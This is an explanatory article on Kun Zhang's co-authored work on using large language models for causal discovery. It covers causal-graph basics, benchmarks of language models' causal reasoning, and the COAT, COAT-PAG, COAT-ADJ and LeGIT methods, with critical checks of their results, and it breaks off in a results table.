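# Kun Zhang's work on large language models and causal discovery

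## Why not simply ask a language model what causes what?

Kun Zhang is a machine-learning researcher who develops methods for causal discovery, which means using data and stated assumptions to infer which variables cause which. He works at Carnegie Mellon University and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), and he helped write causal-learn, an open-source Python library of causal discovery algorithms. In a 2022 MBZUAI profile, *Creating certainty through uncertainty*, he recalls that during his doctorate the prevailing advice in machine learning was to forget causation and study correlation, which made no sense to him. Since 2024 he has co-authored several papers, often led by others, on what large language models can contribute to causal discovery.

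The surest way to learn whether one thing causes another is to intervene, as in an experiment, by setting a variable from outside and seeing what changes. But many interventions are too expensive, too slow or impossible. Researchers cannot assign people to smoke for forty years, for example. Causal discovery tries to infer as much as it can about causes from observations instead. Language models seem to offer a shortcut because their training text contains so much about what causes what.

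### What the data can settle

Suppose a survey shows that people who drink more coffee sleep less. Coffee may reduce their sleep (X → Y), or sleeping less may lead them to drink more coffee (Y → X). A demanding job that the survey didn't measure may also cause both. The job would then be a hidden confounder, an unmeasured common cause of two measured variables. All three explanations fit the same correlation, and surveying more people would not distinguish between them.

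More variables can help. Let C be a flat battery, D an empty fuel tank and B a car that will not start. The causal graph, a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows run from cause to effect, is C → B ← D. Across all cars, flat batteries and empty tanks are unrelated, so C and D are independent. They become dependent given B, because among cars that will not start, a full tank makes a flat battery more likely.

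A chain (C → B → D, or the same with both arrows reversed) and a fork (C ← B → D) produce the opposite pattern, in which C and D are correlated but the correlation vanishes given B. C and D are then conditionally independent, meaning that they carry no information about each other once B is known, or P(C, D | B) = P(C | B) × P(D | B). Both chains and the fork imply only this independence, so no independence test can distinguish them. They make up a Markov equivalence class, the set of causal graphs that imply the same conditional independences. C → B ← D is the only graph in its class, so data can determine the direction of its arrows if there are no hidden confounders.

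Inferring arrows from independences also requires faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data reflects the structure of the causal graph. This assumption fails when effects cancel. If a drug lowers blood pressure directly and raises it by the same amount through a side effect, the drug and blood pressure look unrelated even though two causal paths connect them.

Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, explain how algorithms use these ideas. The PC algorithm starts with a line between every pair of variables and deletes a line whenever some set of other variables makes the pair independent. It then draws the arrows in patterns of the form C → B ← D and works out which other arrows follow from them. PC assumes no hidden confounders. Fast Causal Inference (FCI) drops that assumption and builds a partial ancestral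 graph (PAG), which uses a circle to mark each arrow end that the data leave undecided. For the car, FCI returns C ○→ B ←○ D. The arrowheads mean that B causes neither C nor D. The circle at C means that C may cause B, share a hidden cause with it, or both, and the same holds for D.

FCI can sometimes establish that a hidden confounder exists. In an example from Glymour and colleagues, X causes Y, W causes Z, and an unmeasured U causes both Y and Z. X is then independent of Z, and W is independent of Y. From these independences, FCI puts an arrowhead at both ends of the line between Y and Z, which means that neither causes the other and an unmeasured variable must affect both.

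A related notion is the Markov blanket, the smallest set of variables that makes a target independent of all the others. Without hidden confounders, it consists of the target's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. For example, the blanket of the flat battery is the stalled car and the fuel tank. The Markov blanket matters for COAT, a method by Zhang and co-authors for finding variables in text and images.

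With only two variables, there are no conditional independences to test, so we need stronger assumptions about the form of their relation to determine the causal direction. Suppose Y is a linear function of X plus independent noise, and the noise is not Gaussian (bell-shaped). Regressing Y on X then leaves a remainder that is independent of X, whereas regressing X on Y leaves one that still depends on Y. Zhang and Aapo Hyvärinen extended this asymmetry to relations of the form Y = f₂(f₁(X) + ε), where ε is the noise and f₂ can represent distortion by a measuring instrument. They proved that the direction is identifiable except in five special cases, one of which is the linear relation with Gaussian variables. The proof assumes that X and Y have no hidden confounder, which is often in doubt in practice.

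### Recall and inference

The statistical methods need large samples and strong assumptions, and they often leave the direction of causation undecided. An educated person can say that smoking causes lung cancer without looking at data, and so can a language model. It is not always clear, though, whether the model has recalled the answer or worked it out from evidence. *CausaLab* (Junlin Yang, Dylan Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with the question of whether temperature changes a crystal's resonance frequency. A model may recall the answer from its training text, or it may take measurements, form a hypothesis, change the temperature and infer the answer from what happens. Recall is useful, but it cannot help when nobody has written the answer down yet.

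The best-known argument for simply asking comes from a 2023 study by Emre Kıcıman, Robert Ness, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan. Researchers give the model the names of two variables, with no data, and ask whether or in which direction one causes the other. GPT-3 and GPT-4 beat the best statistical methods on several public datasets, as Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024) recount in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*. One reason for caution is that when Kıcıman and colleagues showed GPT-4 part of the table for a standard collection of cause-effect pairs, it could reproduce 61% of the rest.

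Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) conjectured in *Causal Parrots* that such successes come from reciting causal facts found in the training data. The data includes sentences like "smoking causes cancer", and a model that learns which of these sentences go together can use the correlations between them to answer causal questions. In the paper's own tests, the models of the time were weak even at reciting such facts.

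Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality for Large Language Models*, a survey with Zhang as the last of ten authors, took up the phrase. Language models may be good at explaining causal knowledge that already exists, they wrote, "but not good causal reasoners". They gave four reasons why training on text falls short:

- Text mostly conveys what goes together and seldom labels what causes what.
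- Learning to predict the next word gives a model no means of holding some variables constant while changing others, which is what a "what if" question requires.
- Attention, the mechanism by which transformer networks relate words to one another, tends to pick up spurious associations.
- Initial training does not require a model to detect causal relations, so it has no particular reason to learn how.

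Wu and colleagues made this argument in October 2024, basing it more on how models are built than on measurements. Their examples are single exchanges with Llama 3 and GPT-4o. Their position is also milder than the parrot slogan suggests. Zečević and colleagues held that language models "cannot be causal", whereas Wu and colleagues propose a remedy for each of their four reasons, such as counterfactual training examples or fine-tuning on causal tasks.

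Feng and colleagues tested the recall half of the claim in *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2025). They used OLMo and BLOOM, two models of about seven billion parameters whose training text is public. For each causal relation, they counted statements of the form "A causes B" in that text and asked the model whether A causes B and whether B causes A. The relations came from six published causal graphs, on subjects from obesity to Arctic sea ice, and from two large collections of causal statements.

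Accuracy rose with frequency. For OLMo on the six graphs, the correlation was 0.85 across bands of relations with similar counts. Averaging within bands smooths out the noise of single questions, so this figure overstates how well frequency predicts whether any one answer is correct. For BLOOM on one of the collections, the linear correlation was only 0.01, although bands with higher counts still tended to have higher accuracy (rank correlation 0.69).

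Such counts are not conclusive, since famous relations might be easier for other reasons. Feng and colleagues therefore ran an experiment. They made up 100 causal relations between nonexistent things with names like "blaonge", inserted them in ordinary documents 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times, and trained OLMo further on these documents. Accuracy rose with the number of repetitions. Then they kept 1,000 correct statements of each relation and added up to 1,000 that reversed or negated it. The model's confidence in the correct relation, measured as the share of "yes" among repeated answers, fell. This is much stronger evidence than the counts because the researchers controlled the training text.

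Their counts also qualify the survey's first reason, because they show that text on familiar subjects does state the direction of causation. OLMo's training text contains "smoking causes lung cancer" 13,652 times and the reverse 99 times, and across the relations in the study, correct statements outnumbered incorrect ones by about twelve to one.

Even a causal relation that the model recalls correctly may not hold in the case at hand. Rain causes flooding in a badly drained city during a monsoon, but not in a light shower. When Feng and colleagues added a scenario that favoured the causal relation, GPT-4o's share of "yes" answers on one set of questions rose from 69% to 92%. A scenario that weakened the relation reduced it to 27%. These changes are sensible, but they mean that a question giving only two variable names often has no single right answer. A dataset about a particular population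 can also differ from the general rule in the model's training text.

### Tests with nothing to recall

OLMo and BLOOM are small, old models, and testing them on everyday facts shows little about their ability to infer. A fair test of current models has to exclude anything they could remember, which is hard. CLadder, a widely used benchmark from 2023, generates new puzzles that describe a causal graph in words, give some probabilities and ask a yes-or-no question. Recent reasoning models regularly score above 90%. But in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest, a simple classifier, on surface features of the wording, and it scored 87%. When they deleted the background conditions and the causal graph, without which the puzzles have no determinate answer, the scores of five frontier models fell by between 0.6 and 4.2 percentage points.

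Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models probably saw CLadder's published examples in training and learned the generator's patterns. On CounterBench, a similar benchmark, frontier models scored no better than chance. But the random forest scored 79% there, which suggests that surface clues reveal answers in CounterBench too, and that neither benchmark measures causal reasoning alone.

Interactive tests are harder to pass this way, since the model has to gather its own evidence about a new system. In CausaLab, each episode generates a random system of three to seven variables and presents them as properties of a crystal. The agent sees a few earlier measurements and can change some properties and measure again. It must write down the causal graph and predict the frequency of a second crystal that obeys the same equations.

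GPT-5.2, at its high reasoning setting, predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of six-variable episodes when it could only observe. Its graphs scored 0.47 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of proposed arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found. With a mix of observation and intervention, the graph score rose to 0.80, while prediction accuracy fell to 80%. A model can evidently predict the frequency correctly while proposing the wrong mechanism. Yang and colleagues also found that agents stopped early, leaving about half of their interventions unused, and that failed runs tended to end on a hypothesis that contradicted the agent's own measurements.

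Zhang is the last author of *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test that adds problems found in real data. An agent designs drones and sees damage reports only from those that return. In one scenario, a working antenna reveals the drone to the enemy, so most survivors have broken antennas, which wrongly suggests that antennas should be stronger. Other scenarios add hidden confounders and noisy measurements. The best of 30 models, Claude Opus 4.5, got 68.0% of its drones home, against an achievable 78 to 85%, and only 5 to 7% of sessions earned any credit for explaining the mechanism. Language models graded the explanations and agreed only moderately on the causal criteria, but the survival rates do not depend on those grades.

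*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) compares language model agents with older algorithms by letting both choose interventions on the same simulated systems. Structural Hamming distance is the number of arrows that must be added, removed or reversed to match the true graph. PC with a simple rule for picking the next intervention had an average distance of 4.8, compared with 7.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 9.3 for GPT-5.4. Deb and colleagues call their results a calibration of the benchmark, since a randomly drawn graph matched GPT-5.4 on F1.

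The newest of these tests, *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), gives different results for the strongest models. It tests 13 models on simulated systems whose variables have random strings for names. Each model has a fixed budget for observations and experiments and must name the direct causes of one outcome. This is difficult because changing an indirect cause also changes the outcome. To tell direct causes from indirect ones, the model has to change one variable while holding the others fixed.

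Many models never run such controlled experiments unprompted. When Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the results of controlled experiments, it named exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems. With results from uncontrolled experiments, it did so in 9. The researchers attribute 94.5% of all errors to poor experiments and the rest to misread evidence. Their scoring probably inflates the share blamed on poor experiments, because it counts a variable as never tested if the agent reached its conclusion about that variable by analysing observations.

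GPT-6 Astra runs controlled experiments without instruction, and in one comparison it found the exact set of causes every time. Three weaker models that were given a written five-step procedure did so 87%, 73% and 40% of the time. Ordinary statistics can easily handle the task, and a fixed routine of screening and significance tests succeeded in 299 of 300 trials at the standard budget. But GPT-6 Astra could not have answered by repeating something it had memorized.

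The claim that language models are "not good causal reasoners" is therefore no longer true in general. The four reasons behind it concern training on text alone, and developers now train models well beyond that, so GPT-6 Astra's success limits what those reasons explain more than it refutes them. That success also came under favorable conditions: effects were linear, there were no hidden confounders, and the model could buy experiments. Of the tests above, only *CausalGame* combines hidden confounders with biased samples, and its results include no models newer than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

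The claim about recitation has held up better. A model that receives two variable names and no data can draw only on its training, no matter how capable it is, and the newer tests don't change that. Evidence for a relation that nobody has described has to come from data. But causal discovery algorithms expect data in columns, one for each variable, and much of what people record is text and images.

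## How does COAT turn text into variables for causal discovery?

Suppose an online apple seller wants to know why some customers give higher ratings than others. The seller has hundreds of ratings, each with a written review, but no table with columns for size, taste or smell. Human experts usually choose these columns. *Discovery of the Hidden World with Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced COAT (Causal representatiOn AssistanT), which gives this job to a language model. Zhang is the last of the paper's seven authors. The same group extended the method in *Discovering and Reasoning of Causality in the Hidden World*, a longer paper first posted in 2024 and last revised in October 2026.

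COAT uses a language model to read reviews and suggest variables, and uses statistical tests to draw causal conclusions. It aims to find the Markov blanket of the rating.

### From reviews to a table

In the first round, a language model receives reviews grouped by rating, usually three per group, and proposes factors that might separate the groups. A factor is a variable that the model defines in words, with a criterion for each value. For sweetness, a review scores 1 if the customer likes how sweet the apple is, −1 if the customer is disappointed, and 0 otherwise, including when the review doesn't mention sweetness.

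A second model then scores every review on every factor, a step called annotation. This produces a table with one row per review and one column per factor. Liu and colleagues estimate that annotating 1,000 reviews on one factor costs about $0.15 with GPT-4o-mini, if each review and its instructions total about 1,000 tokens (word fragments).

Next, FCI tests the factors together with the rating. A factor stays in the blanket if it still carries information about the rating once the other factors are known. Suppose sweet apples tend to be juicy, and customers care only about sweetness. Juiciness then correlates with ratings, but the correlation vanishes given sweetness, so juiciness drops out. The experiments use causal-learn's FCI implementation with a partial correlation test, which can miss strongly nonlinear relations.

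One round rarely finds every relevant factor, so COAT looks for the reviews whose ratings the current factors explain least. It groups reviews with similar scores on the factors in the blanket, then picks the cluster in which the ratings are most uncertain. If the factors so far are size and aroma, this might be a cluster of large, fragrant apples whose ratings vary widely. Size and aroma cannot explain those differences, so the missing factors should be easier to spot there. COAT gives the first model examples from this cluster and asks it to propose new factors that don't overlap with the existing ones.

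Rejected factors stay in a pool for later tests because two causes of a common effect can look unrelated until the effect is in the table, like the flat battery and the empty fuel tank. The loop ends when a round leaves the blanket unchanged or after a preset number of rounds. FCI then draws the causal graph.

### How many rounds are enough?

Liu and colleagues prove a bound on how much information about the rating the factors leave unexplained. They measure this by conditional mutual information, which here means how much the full review would further reduce uncertainty about the rating once the factors are known. They describe the language model with two numbers. The perception score p is the probability that a round produces a useful new factor, and the capacity score C is the minimum share of the remaining information that a useful factor accounts for. After s useful rounds, at most (1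 − C)^s of the original information remains unexplained.

For example, with p = 0.5, C = 0.3 and 20 rounds, an average of 10 rounds are useful, with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 2.24. The proof treats the number of useful rounds as normally distributed, so with 95% probability it is at least 10 − 1.645 × 2.24 ≈ 6.3. The share of information that remains is then at most 0.7^6.3, or about 10%. The approximation is close enough here, since an exact calculation gives at least six useful rounds with 98% probability, which leaves at most 12%.

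The weak point is the assumption that p stays above zero while anything remains unexplained, meaning that the model can always find another useful factor. No theorem about causal discovery can establish this, because it depends on the model's knowledge and its ability to spot factors. If ratings depend on a factor the model never proposes, the loop can run forever without finding it.

In their experiments, Liu and colleagues estimated p as the share of proposed factors that were useful. For GPT-4, it fell from 78% in the first round to 61% in the second and 39% in the third. All ten models they tested had a lower share in the third round than in the first. Some decline is natural when there are only five factors to find, and a round with several proposals can succeed even if most of them fail. Still, GPT-4's remaining information was 0.45 after the first round, 0.28 after the second and 0.29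 after the third, which does not look like steady exponential progress.

Another problem is that the bound allows for many unsuccessful rounds, but the algorithm stops at the first round that leaves the blanket unchanged. If every unsuccessful round left it unchanged, a model with p = 0.5 would complete six useful rounds before stopping only 1.6% of the time. The guarantee therefore requires the loop to continue after unsuccessful rounds.

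### Tests on apples and shoulder pain

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called AppleGastronome to test COAT against a causal graph they had chosen. They generated a table of apple attributes and ratings from the graph and had GPT-4 write 200 reviews based on the rows. The rating's Markov blanket contains five factors: size, aroma, taste, nutrition and market potential. Juiciness is a decoy that correlates with the rating but adds no information about it once the other factors are known.

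GPT-4's F1 score for finding the five factors was 0.49 when it was given only the context, 0.72 when it was also given sample reviews, and 0.85 with COAT. But a single round in which GPT-4 was given samples and reasoned step by step scored 0.84, so the full loop hardly improved on it. The single round found slightly more of the true factors (4.33 on average, against 4.00 for COAT), but it usually included juiciness too, which COAT usually rejected.

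COAT's advantage over this stronger baseline was larger for most other models. With Claude 3 Opus, COAT scored 0.97 and the baseline 0.59. Only DeepSeek did worse with COAT (0.78 against 0.86), and its baseline used a slightly newer version of the model. For GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek, COAT found fewer true factors than the single round did. So with the three GPT models, COAT's gain comes from rejecting wrong factors, which the statistical tests are meant to do.

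Liu and colleagues also forced wrong factors into the first round to see whether the loop would recover. Juiciness survived that round but dropped out in the next, once the model had proposed some of the true factors. Colour, which has no bearing on the reviews, failed its first test.

One measure of whether COAT gets the arrows right is again structural Hamming distance (SHD), for which lower is better. If the truth is A → B → C and the estimate is A → B ← C with an extra arrow from A to C, the SHD is 2, one for the reversed arrow and one for the extra. The average SHD was 8.67 when GPT-4 judged each pair of variables separately and 2.33 with COAT. The two averages aren't fully comparable, because GPT-4 judged pairs from the variables found in a single round, whereas COAT's graph covers its own variables.

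For four of the ten models, COAT did worse on two other measures, recall and structural intervention distance. Recall is the share of true arrows that a method finds. Structural intervention distance counts the pairs of variables for which the estimated graph would give a wrong answer about the effect of an intervention.

| Model | Recall, pairwise | Recall, COAT | Intervention distance, pairwise | Intervention distance, COAT |
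|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 1.33 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 3.67 |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 0.62 | 0.47 | 2.33 | 7.00 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 1.33 | 2.33 |

The two measures worsen together because a missing arrow can hide a confounder. An extra arrow need not increase the intervention distance, since adjusting for an unnecessary variable often does no harm. Models that judge pairs of variables tend to infer causation too often, so they find most of the true arrows along with many false ones. COAT removes false arrows but, for these four models, also removes some true ones. The resulting graph may be easier to read but less useful for estimating effects, such as that of a price cut.

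Qwen's results may be even weaker than they appear. Its average F1 for arrows with COAT is 0.70, but its average precision and recall are both 0.47. This could happen if one of three runs found no correct arrows and was left out of the F1 average. Counting that run as zero would lower the average F1 to about 0.47, the same as for pairwise judgments.

A second test used data from a simulator of neuropathic pain diagnosis that Zhang had helped to develop. The target was right shoulder impingement. GPT-4 wrote 100 clinical notes that mentioned only symptoms, so a model had to use medical knowledge to propose the underlying causes. GPT-4's F1 for finding the target's direct and indirect causes was 0.59 from context alone, 0.50 with samples and 0.80 with COAT. Llama 2 7B, a small model, scored 0.80 with samples and 0.86 with COAT. The values of the proposed factors came from the simulator's table,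 as if a doctor had ordered further examinations, so this test did not evaluate annotation.

### Reviews that no customer wrote

Both tests rely on text written by a language model, so a model might do well on AppleGastronome because it recognizes GPT-4's phrasing. To test for this, Liu and colleagues had three newer models, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B, each write a new set of reviews from the same table and then propose factors for all three sets. Precision was close to 1.00 in almost every case, and GPT-OSS-120B's F1 score was between 0.97 and 1.00 on all three sets.

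This makes it unlikely that the results depend on one model's style, but it doesn't show that COAT works on reviews written by customers. The generated reviews go through the attributes in the table almost one by one, and one warns that a small, tart, dry apple poses "a financial risk for suppliers". A real customer might just write "horrible, never again". The near-perfect scores also suggest that the benchmark is now too easy to distinguish between good models.

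Customers also choose what to mention in real reviews, so a score of 0 can mean either that the apple was ordinarily sweet or that the review left sweetness out. If angry customers complain about everything and satisfied ones write only "great", the rating (or the mood behind it) affects which factors get a score other than 0. The scores then reflect how the customer wrote the review as much as what the apple was like. FCI can allow for hidden common causes such as mood, but the seller might still read "sweetness" in the graph as a property of the fruit.

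Liu and colleagues also applied COAT to real data, where there is no known causal graph to check the results against. In one case, a model analysed 60 brain scans, each showing a glioma, a meningioma or no tumour. The final graph contained two factors, contrast enhancement and mass effect, which agree with the medical literature. But the definition of contrast enhancement assigns 1 to a pattern "typical of a meningioma" and −1 to one typical of a glioma. Annotating this factor comes close to guessing the diagnosis, so its dependence on the diagnosis is to be expected.

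In another case, the model wrote code to extract climate measurements related to El Niño from a database, so no language model had to annotate the data. COAT found 13 factors, most of them consistent with earlier research. It also linked soil temperature to changes in sea surface temperature. Liu and colleagues did not find sufficient earlier research on this link and present it as a hypothesis that needs investigation, which seems appropriate.

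### When random errors create false arrows

Annotation can also introduce errors, even when the text is real and the factors are sensible. The guarantee assumes that every conditional independence survives annotation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a poor annotator could violate this assumption, but they argue that capable models make few errors and that these errors are independent of the factors. However, errors that are independent of the factors can still violate the assumption.

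Let W be a fair binary variable, such as whether an apple is sweet. Let X and Y each match W 90% of the time, independently of each other. X could be whether the apple is juicy, and Y whether the customer gives a high rating. X and Y are then independent given W, so X does not belong in the Markov blanket of Y. Now suppose an annotator mislabels W 10% of the time, completely at random. Among apples with label 1, 90% are truly sweet, which gives

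P(X = 1, Y = 1 | label 1) = 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.730.

The probability that X = 1 given this label is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the same holds for Y. If X and Y were independent given the label, the joint probability would be 0.82 × 0.82 = 0.672. The actual joint probability is different, so they are dependent, even though the label errors don't depend on X or Y. Some apples labeled "sweet" are sour, and juiciness helps identify them.

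Even with an error rate of 10%, the false dependence is easy to detect. The partial correlation between X and Y given the label is 0.39. Liu and colleagues derive a sample-size formula for Gaussian variables, which is only approximate here. By that formula, about 50 reviews are enough to detect a correlation of this size 80% of the time. With 200 reviews, FCI would almost certainly keep a mistaken line between juiciness and the rating, and adding more reviews would make this error more likely.

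The longer paper also proposes measuring uncertainty by repeating the selection on 16 random resamples of the data and keeping the factors that appear in at least 80% of them. This protects against sampling noise but cannot detect the problem above, because every resample contains the same kind of labelling errors, so juiciness would be selected nearly every time.

The evidence that annotation errors are independent is also less solid than it seems. Liu and colleagues tested whether the errors were independent of the annotated factors and of each other, and conclude that the errors will not interfere much with causal discovery. Neither test showed dependence for GPT-4, but for GPT-3.5 the test of errors against factors gave p = 0.03, below the 5% threshold the paper uses for FCI. This is weak evidence of dependence, since at least one of four tests would fall below 5% by chance almost a fifth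 of the time. But it contradicts the general statement that the errors are independent of the factors, and GPT-3.5 is one of the models for which the paper reports COAT results.

Better annotators reduce the problem, and current models surely make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5 did. A seller could estimate the error rate by scoring a sample of reviews by hand. But for a factor like taste, two people may disagree about what a review means, and then there is no correct label to compare with the model's.

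## How can a language model help decide which way a causal arrow points?

Even with perfect annotation, COAT can leave the direction of an arrow undecided. Suppose a company's records show that employees who arrive late tend to miss the morning meeting. Lateness may make them miss it, or they may arrive late because they already decided to skip it. A hidden confounder, such as illness, may also cause both. With only these two variables, FCI draws a line with a circle at each end.

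The company could resolve this by measuring more variables or running an experiment. Zhang and his co-authors have used language models to suggest which variables to look for in text and which experiments to run first.

### Looking for more variables

Suppose the employees also send messages explaining their mornings, and some report that their car would not start. Adding this variable gives a graph in which one line connects the car to lateness and another connects lateness to the missed meeting. The car and the meeting are independent given lateness, as both chains and the fork imply, so the circles remain.

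We can find the directions if we also learn from the messages about flat batteries and empty tanks, because FCI then draws arrowheads from both into the stalled car, as in the earlier example. Employees with flat batteries are late more often, but this relation vanishes once we know whether the car started. If lateness also pointed into the stalled car, it would be unrelated to flat batteries across all employees, so the arrow must run from the stalled car to lateness. The same argument applied to the next link shows that lateness causes the missed meeting.

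COAT-PAG, which Liu and colleagues introduced in the longer COAT paper, automates this search. It first runs the basic COAT loop to find the Markov blanket of each variable in the table, then uses FCI to draw a PAG. If a new factor has a circle at its end of a line, COAT-PAG runs the loop again with that factor as the target and redraws the graph. In the example, the first step adds the stalled car. Because the stalled car has a circle at its end of a line, COAT-PAG searches again and finds the battery and the tank. It stops when no such factor remains.

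The deciding pattern may be at the far end of a long chain, so no fixed number of searches is always enough. Liu and colleagues suggest stopping when the budget runs out, which leaves some directions undecided. They prove that COAT-PAG recovers every arrowhead that the text could reveal among the original variables, provided the loop finds every Markov blanket and the independence tests make no mistakes.

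Random annotation errors can do less harm to the direction of an arrow than to a Markov blanket. If the annotator mislabels the car, battery or tank, FCI may draw extra lines among these factors and lateness. But if the errors are independent, the battery and the tank stay independent, and the missed meeting stays independent of all the car trouble given lateness, which the company records directly. These independences are enough for FCI to direct the arrow from lateness to the missed meeting. Correlated errors do more harm because they can make the battery and the tank dependent, as when the annotator reads "car trouble again" as both a flat battery and an empty tank. FCI then can't use their independence to direct the arrow.

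### When the truth contradicts common sense

Liu and colleagues tested COAT-PAG on five causal graphs about apples, each with four variables, including the rating. The method received the rating and one other variable as numbers, and had to find the other two in 2,000 reviews written by a small language model, GLM-4-Flash. Liu and colleagues then checked whether it placed the correct mark (arrowhead, tail or circle) at each end of the line between the two given variables. For comparison, the same models read a sample of reviews and reasoned step by step about the marks.

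| Model | Average, reasoning | Average, COAT | Graph 3, reasoning | Graph 3, COAT | Graph 5, reasoning | Graph 5, COAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48% | 88% | 20% | 80% | 10% | 90% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 60% | 68% | 80% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43% | 74% | 63% | 50% | 0% | 60% |

COAT had the higher average for all three models. Repeating the search helped, since a single round of proposals followed by FCI averaged only 66%, 54% and 63%.

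However, part of the gain comes from distinguishing tails from circles. In graph 1, GPT-4.1-mini's reasoning put the arrowhead in the right place every time but got the other end wrong, so it scored 50%. For arrowheads alone, average F1 rose from 53% to 91% for DeepSeek-V3, but only from 69% to 75% for GLM-4-Plus and from 70% to 76% for GPT-4.1-mini.

In graph 5, an apple's market potential causes its rating. The models tend to assume instead that a good rating improves market potential, which is a sensible guess and was correct in the original AppleGastronome benchmark. GPT-4.1-mini never placed the arrowhead at the rating when it reasoned step by step. Even the correct PAG keeps a circle at market potential, because these four variables are not enough to rule out a hidden confounder. COAT can therefore establish that the rating does not cause market potential, but not that market potential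 causes the rating.

The result was similar for Graph 2, where taste and rating share a hidden cause but neither causes the other. Reasoning scored between 30% and 50%, and COAT scored between 80% and 100%.

The comparison puts the model's reasoning at a disadvantage because the model received only some of the reviews, while COAT ran statistical tests on all of them. A few reviews contain little evidence about causal direction, so the model's answers had to come mostly from its training. Newer models with statistical tools might do better, but without enough data their answers would still be guesses based on common sense.

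With two of the three models, COAT did worse than reasoning in graph 3, which concerns smell and rating. Liu and colleagues don't explain why. The reported spreads imply only four runs for GPT-4.1-mini, so its drop from 63% to 50% amounts to one arrow end out of eight. GLM-4-Plus lost three out of ten. Some of COAT's successes also rest on numbers this small.

### From arrows to the size of an effect

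Once a company knows that an email campaign can affect visits to its website, it will want to measure the effect. Comparing customers who received the email with those who didn't may mislead, for example if the company mostly emailed new customers, who visit more anyway. An adjustment set is a set of variables chosen so that comparing customers with the same values of those variables removes such distortions. It must not include consequences of the email, because adjusting for those could remove part of the effect.

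One way to adjust is to weight each customer by the inverse of the probability of the treatment they got. If 80% of new customers received the email, each new customer who received it counts 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times, and each one who did not counts 1 / 0.2 = 5 times. After weighting, the two groups represent the same number of new customers.

COAT-ADJ looks for an adjustment set in text. It searches for factors on the paths between treatment and outcome, uses COAT-PAG to direct the arrows, and checks whether the graph rules out a hidden confounder of treatment and outcome. The lateness example shows how a graph can do this. If illness caused both lateness and absence from the meeting, late employees whose cars had started would be more likely to be ill, and so to miss the meeting. Car trouble and absence would then be dependent given lateness. If they are independent given lateness, illness cannot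 be confounding lateness and absence. In a test with a confounder that the text did not mention, COAT-ADJ could not rule one out and correctly gave no estimate.

Liu and colleagues tried COAT-ADJ on confounded versions of two marketing datasets. The original data came from randomized experiments, so the true effects were known. In the Hillstrom data, an email raised the share of customers who visited a website by 6.09 percentage points. COAT-ADJ's average estimate was 5.92 with GLM-4-Plus, 5.70 with DeepSeek-V3 and 4.79 with GPT-4.1-mini. When GLM-4-Plus chose the factors by reasoning alone, the estimate was 0.18. The confounder was whether the customer was new, and COAT-ADJ found related factors instead, such as how often the customer shopped.

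The second dataset, Retail Hero, concerns the effect of a text message on purchases, which was 3.32 points. The estimates were fairly close, at 3.16 with DeepSeek-V3, 2.54 with GPT-4.1-mini and 2.39 with GLM-4-Plus, whereas reasoning alone with GLM-4-Plus gave 73.21. But the graph from GLM-4-Plus had no line between the message and the purchase. Taken literally, this means that the message has no effect, which contradicts both the true effect and the estimate of 2.39.

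Liu and colleagues attribute the missing line to a failure of faithfulness, but a lack of data could also explain it. If half the customers received the message and half made a purchase, an effect of 3.32 percentage points would correspond to a correlation of 0.033. Detecting this 80% of the time would take about 7,000 customers, according to the paper's sample-size formula.

The original experiments had only tables, so the social media posts in both tests were synthetic, like the apple reviews. Real customers may never post anything that reveals whether they are new or how old they are, and then COAT-ADJ would have nothing to adjust for.

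### Choosing the first experiments

An experiment can replace the search for more variables. If the company delayed some employees at random, they would miss more meetings, but their cars would start as usual. This one intervention would determine the direction of both lines connected to lateness. With dozens of variables and a limited budget, the hard part is choosing where to intervene.

Li, Chen and six colleagues, including Zhang, proposed LeGIT (Large Language Model Guided Intervention Targeting) in *Can Large Language Models Help Experimental Design for Causal Discovery?* (2025). LeGIT builds on GIT, a numerical method that estimates how much each possible intervention would change the current model of the causal graph and picks the intervention with the largest expected change. These estimates are unreliable at the start because the model is still poor. On a network about car insurance,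 for example, GIT kept choosing variables that affect few others.

LeGIT lets GPT-4o choose the first targets, in four stages:

1. GPT-4o receives the names and descriptions of the variables, but no data. It names the likely root causes, and LeGIT intervenes on three of them. To make the choice more stable, the researchers shuffle the order of the descriptions and combine several answers.
2. LeGIT looks for variables that are still isolated in the estimated graph and asks GPT-4o to choose among them. This adds two targets.
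3. It repeats the interventions on all five targets to make the results more reliable.
4. GIT chooses the targets for the remaining rounds.

GPT-4o's choices fill 10 of the 33 rounds, or 8 for the smallest network. Root causes are attractive early targets because intervening on a variable changes only the variables downstream of it. In the insurance network, GPT-4o suggested risk aversion, socioeconomic status, owning a sports car and driving skill. Changing any of these could affect many other variables, whereas changing the cost of medical treatment after an accident would reveal little.

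Li and colleagues tested LeGIT on four standard networks with simulated data. Each method started with 5,000 observations and received 32 new samples per round. Five people with master's- or PhD-level education also chose targets, using the same information as GPT-4o. The table gives the average SHD and its standard deviation over five random seeds.

| Network | Variables | GIT | Humans | LeGIT |
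|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 37 | 19.6 ± 3.8 | 22.6 ± 5.4 | 17.4 ± 3.6 |
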